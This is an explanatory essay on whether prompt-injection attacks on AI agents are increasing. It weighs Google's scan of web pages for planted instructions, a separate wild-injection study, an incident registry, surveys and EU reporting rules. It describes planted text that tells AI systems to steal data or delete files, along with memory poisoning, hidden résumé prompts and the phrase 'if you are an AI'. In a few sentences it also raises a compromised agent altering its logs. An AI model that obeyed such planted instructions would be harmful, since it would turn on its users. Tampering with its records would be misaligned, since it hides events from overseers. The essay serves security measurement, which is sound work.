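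Researchers' tests support the stronger claim, that agents give attackers a weakness other software doesn't have, better than actual crimes do. Among the attacks in the table, the one using the AGENTS.md file is the strongest evidence for it, and the CodingEagles case would be stronger still if it were independently confirmed. But both also relied on malicious packages. A well-documented theft in which the attacker only sent text to an agent, and the agent carried out every other step, would be much better evidence that criminals can profit from the new weakness alone.

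Such a theft would also be harder to trace than one that used an older method. Investigators know how to trace a stolen token or a malicious package, with help from records that GitHub and npm keep. But a company that doesn't log what its agent read may be unable to tell whether the agent followed an injected instruction or made its own mistake. The table is therefore stronger evidence that old methods work against agent products than that new methods fail.

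## Whether attacks on AI agents are increasing

There is good evidence that reports of attacks on AI agents have increased, and some evidence that attempted attacks have too. There is almost no evidence on whether attackers are more likely to target the average agent than they were a year ago. All the attacks in the table have taken place since July 2025, but such a list can also get longer because more people look for attacks or more companies use agents.

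### Reports, attacks and attacks per agent

Someone who says that attacks are increasing may mean that there are more reports of attacks, more attacks, or more attacks for each agent in use. Two formulas connect these quantities:

reports = attacks × share of attacks reported

attack rate = attacks ÷ agents in use

Suppose researchers count 20 reported attacks in one year and 60 in the next, while the number of agents in use grows from 1 million to 5 million. Reports have tripled, but if every attack is reported, the rate has fallen from 20 attacks per million agents to 12.

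Now suppose that only 10% of attacks became public in the first year and 30% in the second, perhaps because of a new disclosure law. The 20 reports in the first year and the 60 in the second would then each reflect 200 attacks, and the rate would have fallen from 200 per million agents to 40.

The share of attacks that become public could also fall. If attackers got better at hiding and only 5% of attacks became public in the second year, the same 60 reports would reflect 1,200 attacks, and the rate would have risen to 240 per million.

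| Share of attacks reported | Attacks | Attacks per million agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100% in both years | 20, then 60 | 20, then 12 |
| 10% in both years | 200, then 600 | 200, then 120 |
| 10%, then 30% | 200, then 200 | 200, then 40 |
| 10%, then 5% | 200, then 1,200 | 200, then 240 |

All four rows are consistent with a rise from 20 published reports to 60. Nobody could tell whether the number of attacks had stayed the same or grown sixfold without knowing what share of them became public.

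The number of agents is a crude measure of exposure, because an agent that handles a thousand tasks a day reads far more untrusted text than one that handles ten. If the average agent handles ten times as many tasks as last year and faces twice as many attacks, attacks per agent have doubled but attacks per task have fallen by 80%. A company needs the rate per task when deciding whether to give an agent another job, while the total matters more to a security team that has to investigate every attack.

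### Google's scan of archived web pages

The best evidence that attempted attacks are rising comes from Google, whose researchers searched for planted instructions themselves rather than relying on reports. In April 2026 they published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. They first used software to pick out pages with familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". They then used Google's Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious text and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

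The second and third steps were necessary because most of the matches were harmless. Research papers, blog posts and security articles quote prompt injections to explain them, and a phrase search can't distinguish these quotations from attacks. Without these steps, an increase in writing about prompt injection would have looked like an increase in attacks.

Most of the genuine instructions were also fairly harmless. They included pranks, guidance for AI systems that summarise the page, attempts to promote a business, and requests that AI systems leave the site alone. Google's malicious category covered instructions to steal data or destroy files. Many of these looked like experiments by website owners, and Google saw no significant use of the data-theft methods researchers published in 2025.

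Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category had grown by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is better evidence than a growing list of incidents because Google used the same method on old and new pages, so new disclosure rules or more diligent reporting cannot explain the rise. Curiosity could still explain it, since people who read about prompt injection may add injections to their own websites to see what happens.

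The main weakness is that Google gives no absolute numbers, which are needed to judge whether chance could explain the 32% rise. The count of malicious instructions could have risen from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. If instructions appear independently, chance alone typically makes two such counts differ by about the square root of their sum. That is about 11 for the smaller counts, so a difference of 16 would be weak evidence of a real increase. For the larger counts it is about 108, and chance would not plausibly explain a difference of 1,600.

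Google also does not say whether it counted instructions, pages or whole websites, or whether it adjusted for the size of the archive. If Common Crawl happened to save 32% more pages one month, that could produce the same result without any change in what people were planting.

Even if the 32% figure is reliable, it measures growth in the total number of malicious instructions online, which can rise while people add new ones at a constant rate. For example, if 100 pages contain such instructions, and people add 10 more pages each month and remove none, the total rises 30% in three months. To show that attackers are becoming more active, Google would have to count new instructions separately from those already online.

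The scan also leaves out places where many agents work. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that forbid crawling, so it contains little from Facebook, LinkedIn or X. Google says that people have found prompt injections on social media and that it will study them separately. Private email, the route used in EchoLeak, is missing too. If attackers moved from public websites to email, this kind of scan could show fewer attempts while the total was rising.

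Google is not known to have followed up on whether the rise continued after February. At the same pace, malicious instructions would have tripled within a year, but data from two dates three months apart are too little evidence for that projection.

Press coverage made the finding sound more certain. Help Net Security called the increase "sharp", and SecurityWeek's headline, *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, presented a count of instructions on web pages as a count of attacks. A hostile instruction is at most an attempted attack if no agent reads it.

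### An independent count

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), a separate study, gives the absolute numbers that Google left out. It covers about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 matches. After checking these, partly by hand and partly by grouping similar ones, they kept 12,075 and rejected the other 57%.

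The 12,075 instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million, and on only 285 hosts. These counts are minimums, because a search for known English phrases misses disguised instructions and most of those in other languages. A site could also hide its instructions from Common Crawl by showing them only to AI agents.

Counting pages can give a very different result from counting hosts. Khodayari and colleagues had 15,387 instructions in total after adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. One common wording, which told AI systems to tell a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. In a page count, a single website owner who adds a line to every page can therefore outweigh hundreds of others, and could produce a large percentage rise almost alone.

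Very few of the 15,387 instructions resembled the ones that Google calls malicious. Thirteen tried to steal data, and 157 tried to make an AI system run commands, some of which would have deleted files or databases. Together they make up about 1% of the total and come from at most 34 hosts. A 32% increase in a group of this size would add about 54 instructions, which could all come from one or two websites. Google searched different months with different phrases, so its counts may be larger, but the small numbers here are a good reason to want to see them.

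The largest group consisted of 8,469 instructions for AI systems to produce nonsense, such as thousands of random numbers. Several thousand more were meant to stop AI systems from copying personal information or copyrighted text, or to make them reveal that they were not human. Khodayari and colleagues see a conflict between website owners and companies that automatically collect the sites' content. A rise in the total could therefore mean that owners were defending their sites more often, with no increase in crime.

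Khodayari and colleagues also looked for older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages. Of the 8,620 pages with a copy from about a year earlier, 5,672 already contained an instruction then. The study started with pages that had instructions in October 2025, so it could not include pages that had contained one a year earlier and lost it since. The 52% rise from 5,672 to 8,620 therefore does not measure how much more common such pages became.

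Such losses are common. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues revisited the pages that had instructions in their main body and found that about a third of those instructions were gone. Some sites may only have hidden the text from the automated browser. If a similar number had disappeared in the previous year, the total could have stayed level or even fallen.

More planted instructions need not mean many more successful attacks either. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the web pages that contained them, supplying each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models that received only the plain text of the page followed the instructions most often, in 8% of runs, because that format removed the clues that human readers couldn't see the instruction. The test gave the models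 no tools, so it doesn't measure how often real agents would carry out a harmful action.

Counts of attacks rarely include the number of documents checked, but one study of job applications does. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, reports that about 1% of 196,682 résumés, or nearly 2,000, contained hidden prompts intended to influence recruitment software. A single sample cannot show a trend, but researchers could check a similar sample with the same method every year to see whether a larger share of applicants were doing this. Most of these applicants were presumably trying to get an interview rather than steal data.

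### How the registry reached 487 records

Most counts of attacks come from published incidents, and producing a meaningful count takes a lot of work. For the Agent Incident Registry, for example, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability notices, security companies' reports, academic papers, news articles and legal records, and found 602 candidates. To find duplicates, they looked for pairs that shared an identifier, a source, a quotation, a company and date, or a similar title, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

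Kumar and colleagues required each record to have a source they could retrieve and an exact quotation establishing what had happened. They kept 52 unsupported leads out of the registry. A second person then checked all 487 records, but could see the first person's labels. The check could therefore catch mistakes, but it could not show whether two people would agree independently.

If reports of the same attack had not been merged, every widely reported attack would have been counted several times. But merging also gives a large campaign only one record. If criminals replaced many small attacks with a few large ones, the number of records would fall even if the number of victims rose.

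The registry has one record from 2022 and 486 from the years since, but Kumar and colleagues reject its annual totals as a measure of how risk has changed. The registry stops on 5 September 2026, so it leaves out almost a third of that year. The totals also depend on when people publish the attacks. If publication took five months, as it did for EchoLeak, many attacks from the summer of 2026 would be missing from that year's total.

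A more serious problem is that a few prolific publishers supply much of the data. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the harmful or unwanted action, a single research site, Embrace The Red, was the first source for 75, and the ten largest sources supplied 170. If the researcher behind Embrace The Red had stopped publishing for a year, the registry would have shown a fall in incidents even if attackers had been just as active.

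The registry's ten largest sources mostly publish demonstrations, which lowers the share of records that involve realised harm. That share is 24% across all 336 records and 40% without those sources. When researchers publish more demonstrations, the total rises and the average incident looks less harmful.

Kumar and colleagues say that they cannot tell from their duplicates how many events nobody disclosed. In principle, researchers could estimate the total from the overlap between two lists of incidents, much as biologists count the fish in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and catch another batch. If they mark 100 fish and a tenth of the second batch carries a mark, the lake holds about 1,000. But the method works only if appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Journalists and security companies read each other's reports,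 so the same famous cases appear everywhere and the method would underestimate the total.

A chart of rapidly rising attacks would help the researchers' employer, Anaconda, sell its agent-security products. Their refusal to treat the annual totals as a trend is more convincing because it goes against their commercial interest.

Wang and colleagues' smaller catalogue allows a rough comparison by year. It lists 50 incidents involving an attacker in 2025. At the pace of the first ten months, 2026 would end with about 71, an increase of 42%. These totals are good evidence that reports increased, but they include researchers' demonstrations and AI developers' tests, so they don't reliably show that criminals became more active.

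### Other databases, telemetry and surveys

The AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor introduced in a 2021 paper, collects public reports of harm from every kind of AI. According to Kumar and colleagues, it has optional labels for how independently a system acted and whether harm occurred or was only possible. Its total therefore can't be used to measure attacks on agents. An increase in deepfakes or self-driving car accidents would also raise it.

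The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles about AI incidents and hazards. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) plots the monitor's totals and cites the growing number of AI incidents as a sign that attackers are increasingly targeting agents. Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge that this number includes incidents unrelated to security, so the totals show that reports are increasing, but not whether attacks on agents are. They also write that there are relatively few documented attacks on AI in practice, because attackers prefer cheaper methods such as phishing.

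OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes advice on software security, issued a list of the ten main risks for agents in December 2025. Such lists classify types of risk and do not count incidents, so they do not show that attacks are spreading, although they are sometimes cited as evidence of it. Adding up incidents by category can also count the same incident more than once. When Kumar and colleagues applied OWASP's categories to their registry of 487 incidents, 451 records received 964 labels, almost twice the number of incidents.

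Security companies can count attempts against their own customers. Lakera, which sells protection for AI systems, has published 30 days of such data. One month can show which attacks are common, but not whether attacks are increasing. A longer series could still mislead, because the total also rises when the company gains customers or makes its filter more sensitive. The honeypots run by Symantec and Zenity can't show a trend either until someone repeats the measurement with the same decoys.

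A widely quoted survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, found that 88% of organisations had "confirmed or suspected" security incidents involving AI agents. That phrase covers both proven break-ins and false alarms, and a company with one doubtful incident counts as much as a company with a hundred serious ones.

High survey figures can also result from companies using more agents. If each agent has a 1% chance of an incident in a year, independently of the others, a company with 10 agents has about a 10% chance of at least one incident, and a company with 200 agents has about an 87% chance. A survey could show a large rise in the share of affected companies even if no agent had become less safe. Once that share has reached 88%, later surveys can show a rise of at most 12 percentage points.

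Investigators who respond to break-ins see real victims, so their judgement is more valuable than most surveys. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a September 2026 threat report from Google. Google reported that one group collected credentials for AI tools and sold them to other criminals, and that spies and extortion gangs increasingly sought companies' private AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026. This supports the claim that attacks on AI-related targets have increased, but it applies only partly to deployed agents, because stealing an unreleased model is not an attack on a deployed agent.

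### Why the share of attacks reported changes

The share of attacks on agents that is reported could plausibly triple in a year, as assumed in the examples at the start of this section, because the number of people looking for attacks and the rules about publishing them are both changing quickly.

Researchers look for vulnerabilities where they expect results and recognition, which helps explain the hundreds of vulnerability records for OpenClaw. Kumar and colleagues add that companies with well-run disclosure programmes become more visible. If a company invites researchers to test its agent and publishes their findings, the agent may therefore look more dangerous than one from a rival that threatens to sue researchers.

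Laws can change the totals even more abruptly. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues note that it has applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. If European reports jump around any of these dates, analysts should consider the law as the cause before concluding that attacks have increased.

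The law will also leave out many attacks, because a company has to report a compromise only if it leads to harm. If an attacker takes control of a company's agent and tries to make a payment, but the bank blocks it, the company might have nothing to report under Article 73. Better safeguards could therefore reduce the number of reports even while attackers were trying more often.

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that companies may under-report if they fear exposing trade secrets, and compare this with the difficulty of verifying compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons. They give European aviation as a more hopeful example. The law there combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details, and avoids punishing people for honest mistakes.

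Even good reporting doesn't produce a reliable trend by itself. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA's voluntary system for reporting aviation safety problems, like their own registry, merges multiple reports of the same event. But NASA says its reports can't be used to measure how often problems occur or to establish a stable trend. Pilots may report more near misses after a campaign that encourages them to, even if flying has become safer.

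Some attacks on agents will also be missed because the evidence disappears. The AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short for an attack that corrupts an agent gradually. An attacker who plants a false instruction in an agent's memory in January might not use it until August, and by then the company may have deleted the record of how the instruction got there.

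### What data would settle the question

| Claim | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| More reports | Growth in Wang and colleagues' catalogue and the OECD's monitor | Strong |
| More attacks | Google's 32% rise in malicious instructions on web pages, and its investigators' accounts of thefts | Moderate for some kinds of attack, weak overall |
| More attacks per agent | No repeated count with a known number of agents or tasks | Very weak |

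Reports of attacks have increased, but to find out whether attacks themselves have increased, researchers need to measure them the same way for several years. Google could publish the number of malicious instructions it finds each month, counted by website as well as by page, with new ones separated from old. Security companies could keep an unchanged set of honeypots online and report how many separate attackers tried to break in.

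Companies also need to know what share of real attacks they notice. They can estimate this by having their own testers attack their agents without warning the staff who monitor them. If the staff notice 30 of 100 test attacks and 60 real ones, there were probably about 200 real attacks, assuming the test attacks are as hard to detect as the real ones. Repeating the tests each year would show whether detected attacks rose because there were more attacks or because staff noticed a larger share of them.

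In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues published a proposal with contributions from 23 experts that would make individual incidents easier to identify and compare. They recommend that a company record everything the agent read and wrote, including changes to its memory, and where any outside data came from. The company would also record which tools the agent used, whose identity it used for each action, and how much freedom it had in practice. These records would help investigators tell an attack from an agent's own mistake, and so count each incident correctly.

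Logging this much also creates risks. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a compromised agent might alter its logs, and that someone could attack a company mainly to force it to reveal confidential information in its report. They suggest publishing broad categories instead of detailed descriptions. The categories have to be narrow enough to distinguish prompt injection from a stolen password, but broad enough that readers cannot identify the victim company.

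Even perfect incident reports would give only the number of attacks. Calculating the attack rate also requires the number of agents and tasks, which the companies that run popular agents, such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, are best placed to provide. Suppose one of them reported 300 confirmed compromises in 10 billion tasks in one quarter and 450 in 30 billion tasks a year later. Compromises would have risen by half, but the rate would have fallen from 30 to 15 per billion tasks.

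Companies should break these figures down by type of agent, because an overall average can hide a rising rate among the more dangerous ones. In this example, most of the extra 20 billion tasks might be web searches by assistants that cannot send anything or spend money. Agents with access to payments might have handled 1 billion tasks in each quarter and accounted for 200 of the first 300 compromises and 400 of the later 450. Their rate would then have doubled while the company's overall rate halved.
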